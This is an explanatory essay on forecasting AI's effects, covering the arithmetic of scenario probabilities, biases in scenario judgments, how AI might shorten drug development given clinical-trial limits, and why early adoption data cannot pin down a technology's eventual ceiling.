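The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", the endings share a history until 2027, when a fictional company stakes its future on a training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors lose interest, and people go on using cheaper, more limited AI. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival then releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and within months people have removed its safeguards and are using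 it for cyberattacks. The scenario's assumptions, listed before the story begins, include slow adoption by businesses.

The Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios, and readers can't infer them by counting how many scenarios end the same way, because the set leaves out some possible outcomes. For example, it has no scenario in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre says it left this outcome out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

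### The probability of the whole story

Suppose a story contains ten milestones, each with an 80 percent chance of happening by its date. If they are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

So a reader could find every entry likely and still have to conclude that the story as a whole will probably not come true.

Milestones in a story are rarely independent, however. Let all ten depend partly on one shared cause, such as AI that greatly speeds up science. The cause has a 70 percent chance of being present. If it is, each milestone has a 95 percent chance, and if it is not, each has a 45 percent chance. A single milestone is exactly as likely as before:

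0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80.

But the chance of all ten is now

0.7 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 0.42.

| | Independent milestones | Milestones with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each milestone | 80% | 80% |
| Average number that happen | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that all ten happen | 11% | 42% |
| Chance that five or fewer happen | 3% | 22% |

Almost all of the 42 percent comes from the shared cause. The full story has a 60 percent chance if the cause is present and about a one in 3,000 chance if it is absent. The ten dates are therefore largely a single forecast about that cause. Because the milestones also tend to fail together, a large failure is more likely, as the last row shows.

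With the shared cause, a reader should revise the remaining forecasts after the first result. A miss lowers the chance of each of the other nine milestones from 80 to 54 percent, and a success raises it to 87 percent. If the milestones were independent, each chance would stay at 80 percent whatever the first result.

Oesterle openly bases his timeline on the assumption that even weaker forms of AI will drastically accelerate science and its practical use. This assumption supports his dates for generative nanotechnology in 2035, widespread early detection of cancer in 2036 and a life expectancy of 120 for teenagers in 2039. If AI speeds up science only slightly, all three dates become doubtful. AI progress has a similar role in "A History of the Future", which also depends on developers learning in time how to control their systems' goals.

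If ten milestones each have an 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent. But if each figure assumes that all the earlier milestones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11 percent, even if the milestones depend on one another. The last milestone then has the same chance, unless it can happen without all the earlier ones.

### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

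Adding an event to a story cannot make the story more probable, since every future that contains both A and B also contains A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested students and professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* and showed that people's estimates often break this rule.

The forecasters were among 115 participants at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them analysts who worked in forecasting and planning. One group estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. In a similar test, 245 students judged several events, including a flood. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates.

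| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent (forecasters) | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |

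In each case the longer description got the higher estimate, more than three times as high in the first. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge the chance that both will happen, and that the first probability, which is higher, then raises their estimate of the second.

A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned from the question a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had not thought of. Their higher estimate would then be due to the other group's failure to imagine that route, rather than to an error in their own logic.

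Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain this way, because each person saw both options. They asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second option. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, 29 percent made the error. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the longer statement attractive, and a scenario consists largely of such links.

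The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what happens when experts develop scenarios themselves. Consultants sell this exercise as a cure for overconfidence because it makes clients consider how they could be wrong. Tetlock had political experts imagine many possible futures for Canada's unity and Japan's economy (Econlib, 2006). He found that the exercise could make their probabilities incoherent, with the chances they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes adding up to more than 100 percent.

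In an invented example, an expert gives three rival outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. After working through a vivid story about each, the expert raises them to 60, 45 and 35 percent, a total of 140. Each story made its own outcome easier to believe without making the others harder to believe. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100 but doesn't show whether the new proportions are better than the old ones.

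The experts who were usually better at forecasting were more susceptible. Tetlock calls them "foxes", who draw on many ideas, as opposed to "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 percent as much as probability theory prescribed, and hedgehogs by only 19 percent. Openness to new evidence helps a forecaster, but the new material in this case was fictional.

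Scenarios can do less damage if the people writing them keep their probabilities consistent. *Better forecasting*, by Collins, describes a later project that trained forecasters for less than an hour a year, some in probabilistic reasoning and others in scenario development. The scenario course taught people to identify drivers, consider best and worst cases, and make sure their probabilities added up to 100 percent. Collins counts the training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgments. It is unclear how much the scenarios contributed, because the course also taught the rule about adding up probabilities, which Tetlock's experts had broken.

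### The case for detailed stories

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can correct an overconfident story, but it can also make a likely event look nearly impossible. Someone who splits an event into ten steps and gives each 80 percent will get 11 percent for the whole event. Splitting the same event into twenty steps at 80 percent each gives 1 percent. Smaller steps should usually get higher probabilities, and people who are reluctant to write "99 percent" will end up with a total that is too low.

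They may also forget to update each milestone's probability to reflect the earlier successes. In the example with the shared cause, the first milestone has an 80 percent chance. The second has an 87 percent chance if the first happens, the third has a 91 percent chance if the first two happen, and the tenth has a 95 percent chance if the first nine happen. A critic who uses 80 percent for every milestone calculates an 11 percent chance that all ten happen, when the actual chance is 42 percent.

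Other routes to the same outcome are also easy to overlook. Five independent routes to an outcome, each with an 11 percent chance, give it about a 44 percent chance overall. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. So although the exact events of "A History of the Future" are very improbable, this is only weak evidence against its broader conclusion that governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need.

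Detail is also useful even if the story is improbable, because it gives critics something more definite to correct than a vague prediction such as "AI transforms physics" would. In L Rudolf L's story, AI unites general relativity and quantum mechanics in a new mathematical framework in 2028. One reader objected that physicists already have plenty of frameworks and lack the data to choose between them, because the relevant effects appear at energies far beyond any foreseeable experiment. L Rudolf L admitted to not being an expert, but defended the milestone as a mathematical advance that experiments would still need to confirm.

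Another reader, who had been studying whether AI could help someone engineer a pandemic, thought meaningful help might come earlier than 2027, the story's date. Biologists were already getting detailed laboratory advice from AI every day in March 2025. Such corrections depend on who happens to read the story, and they aren't possible for claims that nobody can yet check, such as how voters will react to robots in 2032.

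Kokotajlo questioned an assumption that affects much more of the timeline. He first wondered why the American economy grows by only 5 percent a year in the early 2030s when AI is already so capable. He found the explanation in a later passage, where AI is still only about as good as people at long tasks with unclear goals. He then asked why AI companies would not have solved that problem by 2031, or at least found a way around it. If they had, the slow growth would be hard to explain, and many of the dates that follow would have to be earlier.

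## From laboratory result to approved treatment

In "A History of the Future", clinical trials largely determine when cures arrive, as they do for real drugs. A new drug has to go through years of tests in people, and most fail. To predict when a medical milestone will happen, a forecaster therefore has to know which stage the treatment has reached, how long the remaining stages take, and what share of treatments get through them.

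### The stages and their rates

In the discovery stage, researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They then test the molecule on cells and animals. *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, an essay on the timing of drug development, estimates that this work takes four to seven years. Once trials in people begin, the company can still change the dose, the choice of patients and the design of the trials, but not the molecule.

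The trial and review durations in the table below come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and are for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which analysed 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease.

| Stage | Purpose | Duration | Share that pass |
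|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Find a molecule and check it for toxicity | 4–7 years | Depends on what counts as a candidate |
| Phase I | Test safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Confirm the benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
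| Review | A regulator decides whether to approve the drug | 1.3 years | 91.8% |
| Reimbursement | Insurers or health systems decide whether to pay | Months to years | Varies by country |

The chance that a drug entering Phase I eventually wins approval is the product of four of these rates:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067, or about one in 15.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives different success rates in its public guide, quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, of about 70 percent for Phase I, 33 percent for Phase II and 25 to 30 percent for Phase III. At those rates, 6 or 7 percent of drugs would pass all three phases, before review. That overall rate is roughly the same as the other source's, although the rates for individual phases differ.

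An average success rate can mislead a forecaster interested in a particular disease. Chancellor found that 19.1 percent of drugs for blood diseases went from Phase I to approval, but only 4.5 percent of drugs for respiratory diseases did. The overall rate has also fallen from 10.4 percent in an analysis published in 2014, partly because companies now look for signs of benefit as early as Phase I and abandon weak drugs sooner. This saves money and does patients no harm.

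Trials have become longer too. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), the median time in clinical development reached 10 years in 2025, partly because of slow recruitment and long gaps between trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that those gaps grew by three months. Regulatory review explains little of this. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to a paper by OpenAI.

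Patients may still be unable to get a drug after it is approved. In surveys by EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, the average wait between approval and availability in European health systems was about a year and a half, with large differences between countries.

### What faster discovery can save

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) discusses an Anthropic model that promised to help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If everything from the first idea to the pharmacy sped up as much, 10 to 15 years would shrink to little more than one. But most of that time comes after the design. Suppose discovery takes 4 years, and trials with review take 8. Making discovery ten times faster gives

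4 ÷ 10 + 8 = 8.4 years instead of 12.

Making discovery ten times faster shortens the whole path by 30 percent, and even instant discovery would leave 8 years. If trials and review take 10.5 years, as in the table above, the same speedup would cut the total from 14.5 years to 10.9.

The next table compares this with other changes to the 12-year path.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and review | Total |
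|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Discovery is ten times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| One trial replaces Phases II and III | 4 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| The drug qualifies for accelerated approval | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Discovery is ten times faster and one trial replaces Phases II and III | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined Phase II and III trial takes 37 months, against 6.7 years for the two in sequence. That would save about 3.6 years without AI, as much as tenfold faster discovery would. However, the 37 months are based on trials in ALS, a nerve disease that kills most patients within a few years, so six months of observation per patient can be enough. Trials for a slower disease would need to observe patients for longer.

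The table leaves out higher success rates because they would not shorten the trials of a drug that succeeds, but they would make the milestone more likely. If ten companies each take one drug for the same disease into Phase I, and each drug has a 6.7 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or 50 percent. If AI doubled each drug's chance, this would rise to 76 percent. Both figures assume that the drugs fail independently, but drugs with the same mistaken target would probably fail together. If a whole generation of drugs fails, the next may arrive a decade later, so choosing a better target could bring a cure forward by more than anything in the table.

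There is a lot of room for this kind of improvement. *Six decades of evidence*, a review of why drugs fail in trials, attributes about 77 percent of reported failures to biological factors. Adding more candidates without improving their quality seems to help much less. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* points out that the number of drugs in development doubled while FDA approvals stayed near 50 a year. However, Formation Bio is a drug developer with a commercial interest in blaming trials.

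Accelerated approval often depends on the trial's endpoint, the result it measures. A clinical endpoint is something patients care about, such as survival or a broken bone. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that predicts a clinical endpoint, such as bone density. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval finish clinical development about three years sooner. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of disease that qualify, so it isn't safe to subtract three years from every drug's development time.

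Osteoporosis is a disease with a slow endpoint. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, reports that 83.7 percent of osteoporosis drugs pass Phase III, compared with an average of 57.8 percent, partly because the disease has an unusually good animal model. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Trials measure fractures, which are rare, so each trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Bone density could replace fractures as the endpoint, but researchers spent 12 years trying to get regulators to accept it. The delay came from scattered data, weak funding and an unclear procedure, none of which a better drug would have fixed.

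Longer life is the hardest outcome to test quickly. Regulators do not yet accept any biomarker as proof that a drug extends the lives of healthy people. A trial in 75-year-olds could show a lower death rate within several years, because many people that age die within that time. But if a 60-year-old starts taking a drug in 2030, nobody can confirm before 2090 that the person has lived to 120.

### Gene therapy since 1990

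Gene therapy treats disease by adding, replacing or changing genes in a patient's cells, often with a disabled virus to carry the DNA. In September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health began the first authorised gene therapy trial. They took white blood cells from a four-year-old girl with ADA deficiency, an inherited immune disorder, added a working copy of the gene she lacked, and returned the cells to her. She did well, but she was also taking a replacement enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

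The first clear success came in 2000, when a team in Paris led by Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo restored the immune systems of infants with a related disorder, SCID-X1. The 1964 Delphi panel had given that same year as its median date for correcting hereditary defects.

The field had already suffered a serious setback in September 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a metabolic disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus. Later, at least five of the 20 boys in the Paris trial and a similar one in London developed leukaemia, because the virus used to treat them had inserted its DNA near genes that control cell growth. One of them died. The Paris team had announced its success after ten months, but the cancers appeared two to six years after treatment, so a one-year trial would have missed them.

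China approved the first commercial gene therapy, a cancer treatment called Gendicine, in 2003. Europe approved Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, in 2012. It cost about a million euros, and only one patient had received it commercially when its maker gave up the licence in 2017. That year the US approved its first gene therapies, including Kymriah, which reprogrammes the immune cells of leukaemia patients, and Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness. Europe approved a gene therapy for ADA deficiency in 2016, 26 years after the 1990 trial for the same disease.

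Gene editing moved faster. In 2012 biologists showed that CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, could cut DNA at a place they chose. Doctors were treating patients with inherited blood disorders by 2019, and in November 2023 the UK approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia. A small trial was enough because the effect was very large. Of the 31 sickle cell patients whose results the FDA could assess, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

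In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medication, though his doctors did not call him cured. The usual trial phases make no sense for a treatment with one possible patient, and the FDA had allowed this one under its rules for individual cases. In November 2025 the agency's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, in which good results from several such patients could support approval of a group of personalised treatments.

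No registry counts everyone who has received gene therapy, and the numbers for individual treatments vary widely. Tens of thousands of cancer patients have had treatments like Kymriah. More than 3,000 children had received Zolgensma, for the muscle-wasting disease SMA, by 2023. Casgevy had reached fewer than 200 people by the end of 2025, out of about 60,000 its maker considers eligible. It costs $2.2 million in the US, and patients need chemotherapy and months of preparation. The US National Intelligence Council's *The Future of Biotech* (2021) warned that treatments tailored to individuals might stay beyond most people's reach for 20 years.

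### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument that AI will greatly speed all this up is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has worked in biology. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and expects it to prevent or cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. The 5 to 10 years begin only once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

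His first premise is that such an AI would do a biologist's whole job. It would choose and design experiments and run them through robots or by instructing people, as a professor directs graduate students. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies that biology is slow mainly for physical reasons. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide about once a day. He also describes a London laboratory that took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on a dish. Human assistants could notice it, but then the number of trained people would limit how many experiments the AI could run.

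Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as CRISPR, for measuring or changing living things. He thinks more talent could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.

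This evidence is suggestive, but it comes only from ideas that worked. In 1995 CRISPR was one of many puzzling features of bacteria, and a clever researcher would still have had to find out which were useful. Amodei's other evidence is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* objects that this problem was unusually suitable for AI, because a huge, clean set of known protein shapes already existed and scientists could check the answers. Nobody has comparable data on how tumours develop in living people, and measuring the contents of a cell usually kills it.

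The prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress assumes ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years. Amodei rejects a hundredfold speed-up because some experiments depend on earlier ones and each takes a minimum time. Others think he is too cautious. One commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* sees no reason for AI to stop improving near the level of the best humans, and expects far more energy and computing power to make many problems solvable by brute force. Amodei answers that AI will keep improving, but other limits will increasingly determine how much this helps.

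Trials are the most important of those limits. Amodei says they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so a company needs a huge trial to detect the benefit. Drugs with large effects would get through trials and review in about a year. If discovery also became ten times faster, the 12-year path would shrink to 1.4 years, enough for three successive attempts at a cure in five years. If trials and review still take 8 years, there is time for only one attempt in ten years. His medical forecast therefore depends at least as much on the length of trials as on the intelligence of the AI.

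Teslo objects that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Companies still have to recruit patients and wait for results, however good the drug is. (She takes the one-year figure from an interview in which it was actually the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, who supposed it. Amodei said only that trials would go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". His essay does give the figure, however.)

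A calculation shows where each of them is right. For a trial with two equal groups, the standard formula for the number of fractures it must record is about

31.4 ÷ (ln r)²,

where r is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. (The 31.4 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.) A drug that prevents 40 percent of fractures has an r of 0.6 and needs about 120. A drug that prevents 80 percent has an r of 0.2 and needs about 12, so the trial could make do with roughly an eighth of the participants or finish much sooner. Being confident that a drug works does not shorten its trial, but a large effect can. Twelve fractures would say very little about side effects, though, and the boys in Paris had a large benefit followed by a delayed harm.

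Amodei's main precedent is the COVID-19 vaccines. FDAnews (2021) reports that they took an average of seven months from the first trial to emergency authorisation, against a median of nine years and four months for vaccines approved in the previous five years. This shows that trials can be very fast when governments pay in advance and treat them as urgent. But the virus was also spreading so widely that unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it, so the trials produced results within months. Trials of treatments for Alzheimer's disease or ageing would not produce results so quickly. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models will reduce the need for human trials in such cases. He concedes in a footnote that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan, they might not know it within the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers.

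Amodei's last premise is that people generally use medicines once they exist. This is fair compared with many other technologies, but Glybera and Casgevy are clear exceptions. In the interview with Patel, Amodei mentioned the polio vaccine, which is decades old and still hasn't reached everyone. He worries most about poor countries, where he does not expect markets to distribute new cures.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei gives regulation more attention. He writes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems, and that a surge in new candidates would overload both. He argues that agencies should decide now what they would require before accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, surrogate endpoints, and comparison groups built from existing data, so that they could adopt these methods as soon as the methods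 work.

How much testing a regulator can safely drop depends on what it already knows. In the Petrie-Flom Center article, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi contrast biosimilars with a first drug against an untested Alzheimer's mechanism. A biosimilar is a near copy of an existing biological medicine, and laboratory comparison can often make another trial of its benefits unnecessary. That isn't true of the Alzheimer's drug, because nobody knows whether the mechanism matters in people. Amodei's most ambitious cures would mostly be like the Alzheimer's drug.

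Teslo would rather make small early trials easier, so that researchers learn more from people sooner. In Australia, most such trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the regulator, and industry leaders told her that trials start about twice as fast there as in the US. Amodei's plan needs such trials too, because an AI can learn which biomarkers predict long-term health only from people whose long-term health has been recorded.

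### AI-designed drugs in 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA should decide on in early 2027. It is a disputed example because its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation along with machine learning. Its target was also already known, since the FDA had approved another drug against the same protein in 2022.

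Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is a better test because Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

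In two analyses, drugs developed with AI passed Phase I more often than other drugs, but not Phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Close to 90 percent passed Phase I, well above the historical 40 to 65 percent, but only about 40 percent passed Phase II, similar to the historical rate. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I 75 percent of the time, considerably more often than those of similar companies, and did no better or worse in Phase II. Too few had completed Phase III to judge their success rate there.

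The Phase I advantage could mean that AI designs safer molecules, or that companies use AI mostly on well-understood targets, where unexpected safety problems are rarer. Roland reports that the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. He also argues that if AI were merely getting weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, and they don't. The advantage therefore probably improves a drug's overall chance of approval. Replacing Chancellor's 47.3 percent for Phase I with 75 percent, and leaving the other rates unchanged, raises that chance from 6.7 to 10.6 percent.

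That is close to a Goldman estimate in the newsletter *Must AI cure cancer?*, which gives about 10 percent for AI-developed drugs, compared with 6 percent historically. No AI-developed drug has been approved yet, so the 10 percent must rest partly on assumptions about the later stages.

Phase II matters most for Amodei's argument, because drugs with dramatic effects should pass it far more often than ordinary ones. So far, AI-designed drugs have not passed it at a much higher rate, but this is evidence about older AI systems. A molecule stays the same throughout its trials, so AI-designed drugs with Phase II results in 2026 mostly come from systems in use years earlier. Current models could be much better even though no trial has shown it. Amodei has acknowledged the lack of results. Transformer reports that in August 2026 he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they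 had not yet delivered on their big promises.

Regulators have begun to change the rules. In 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace some animal tests, to drop most comparative efficacy trials for biosimilars, and to review selected drugs in one or two months. Its reviews already take less than ten months on average, so the faster ones would save eight or nine months. In February 2026 its leaders said they would normally require one pivotal trial instead of two. That will save a lot of money, but less time than it might seem, because companies often run the two trials simultaneously.

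None of this has yet shortened development as a whole, which took longer in 2025 than in 2024. At the 2025 median of 10 years, a drug that enters Phase I in December 2026 would win approval in late 2036. For AI-designed cures to be in use by 2030, either the drugs must already be well into trials or trials must become several times faster than they are today.

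## Adoption curves and why early data do not settle them

Regulatory approval or a software release makes a technology available, but forecasters must also estimate when people will adopt it. They often do this by fitting a curve to the first few years of adoption data and extending it to later years. These curves are often S-shaped because a few people start, many follow, and growth slows as the remaining non-users become fewer or harder to persuade. But the early part of the curve looks much the same whether a fifth or four fifths of possible users will eventually adopt the technology.

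### The logistic curve

The simplest S-shaped curve rests on two assumptions. People adopt after contact with existing adopters, so growth is proportional to the share who have already adopted. Growth also slows as the technology uses up its eventual market. If a is the share of possible users who have adopted, and K is the ceiling at which that share levels off, then

da/dt = r × a × (1 − a/K),

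where r is the yearly growth rate while adopters are still rare. Under this equation, ln(a/(K − a)) rises by exactly r every year. The logarithm is zero when a equals K − a, which is when half of the eventual adopters have adopted. If t0 stands for that moment, then ln(a/(K − a)) = r(t − t0), and solving for a gives the logistic curve:

a(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))).

Here t is time in years and exp is the exponential function. An r of 0.4 means early growth of about 49 percent a year, since exp(0.4) is 1.49. Adoption rises from 10 percent to 90 percent of the ceiling in 4.4/r years, or 11 years if r is 0.4. Growth in percentage points is fastest at the midpoint, t0.

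### The Bass model

If people adopted only after contact with an adopter, nobody could go first. Frank Bass solved this problem in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by adding people who adopt independently. In his model, people who have not yet adopted do so at a yearly rate of

p + q × F(t),

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The coefficient p covers independent adoption, for example after seeing an advertisement, and q covers imitation. Multiplying this rate by the share still to come gives the speed of adoption:

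dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The number of adopters at any time is F multiplied by m, the eventual total. If p is zero, F follows a logistic curve with r equal to q.

*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and 16 million eventual buyers. The table shows the first five years, year by year, in millions of units.

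| Year | Still to buy at the start | Independent buyers | Imitators | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 1.63 | 2.38 |

Sales peak in the fourth year, when imitation is still growing but the number of remaining buyers is shrinking faster. If q is smaller than p, sales fall from launch onward, as they do for a blockbuster film.

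Most products start more slowly than this one. Researchers have fitted the model many times, and by 1990 *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann) had combined 213 applications from 15 articles. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes that summarises this literature, puts the average p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and the average q between 0.38 and 0.53.

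Even within these ranges, the predicted dates vary widely. New adoption peaks ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, which is about 5 years if p = 0.03 and q = 0.53, but more than 16 if p = 0.0007 and q = 0.38. So a forecaster who knew the ceiling exactly and used only average values for p and q could still be wrong about the peak by a decade.

### One start, two ceilings

Forecasters rarely know the ceiling. Two technologies could both start at 1 percent of possible users with a growth rate r of 0.4, yet one could level off at 20 percent and the other at 80.

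| Years after the start | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 15% | 33% |
| 15 | 19% | 67% |

After three years, the two technologies are a quarter of a percentage point apart in adoption. A random survey of 1,000 people that finds 3 percent adoption has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, which is too large to detect that difference. After fifteen years, one technology is a niche product, while two thirds of possible users have the other.

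The reason is in the growth equation, where the ceiling appears only in the factor 1 − a/K. At 1 percent adoption this factor is 0.95 for the lower ceiling and 0.99 for the higher one, so both technologies grow at almost the full rate r. While a is small, the logistic formula is approximately

a(t) ≈ K × exp(−r × t0) × exp(rt).

A logistic adoption curve has the form K / (1 + exp(−r × (t − t0))), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the curve is approximately K × exp(−r × t0) × exp(r × t). The growth rate r can be estimated from early data because it determines how fast the last term grows. But K and t0 can't be estimated separately, because many pairs of values give the same product, K × exp(−r × t0). If r is 0.4 per year, for example, quadrupling the ceiling and moving the midpoint about three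 and a half years later leaves that product unchanged.

More frequent measurements hardly help. A curve with an 80 percent ceiling and a growth rate r of 0.372 starts at 1 percent and reaches the same value in the third year as the curve with the 20 percent ceiling. Between those points, the curves never differ by more than about 0.02 percentage points. A survey would need roughly two million respondents to detect a gap that small. By the fifteenth year, the curve with the higher ceiling is at 62 percent and the other is at 19 percent. Growth from 1 to 3 percent in three years implies an r between 0.36 and 0.40 for any ceiling above 20 percent, so the data do determine the growth rate fairly well.

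Small survey errors can therefore change the fitted ceiling greatly. If the true ceiling is 80 percent and the third-year survey result is 3.0 percent instead of 3.2, a forecaster who assumes an r of 0.4 will calculate a ceiling of 20 percent. If the result is 3.4 percent, no ceiling fits, because adoption has grown faster than it would at that rate without a limit.

### How estimates move as data arrive

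Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as each new observation came in. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted, which implied that growth was nearly over. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, q (the imitation coefficient) fell by about 10 percent, and p (the innovation coefficient) rose by about 15 percent. If that relationship held throughout, doubling the number of adopters would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40 percent.

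Estimates from the Bass model can drift even when the model is correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial data from the model, added noise and fitted the model again, and the estimates drifted by about the same amounts as they had for real products. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, the method could put the ceiling 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. The bias was worse with noisier data, fewer observations, and a last observation further from the ceiling. In six innovations, more flexible models made the drift larger, presumably because the same few data points had to determine more parameters.

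Raising every estimated ceiling by a fixed amount would not reliably correct for this, because the estimates don't always drift in the same direction. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* reports that the direction depends on the shape of the true curve. In simulations and twelve real data sets, estimates of the ceiling fell as more data arrived when the true curve had a longer late tail than the Bass model allows. Early forecasters can't see the late tail, so they don't know which way to adjust.

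### Hybrid corn

The classic study of a complete set of adoption curves concerns hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing separate inbred lines. It yields about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. In 1925 Henry Wallace, who founded a hybrid seed company the following year, wrote of the coming revolution, "I am certain that it will come within 10 or 15 years." He was right about Iowa, where the hybrid share of corn acreage rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, but hybrids had barely begun to spread in Alabama by then.

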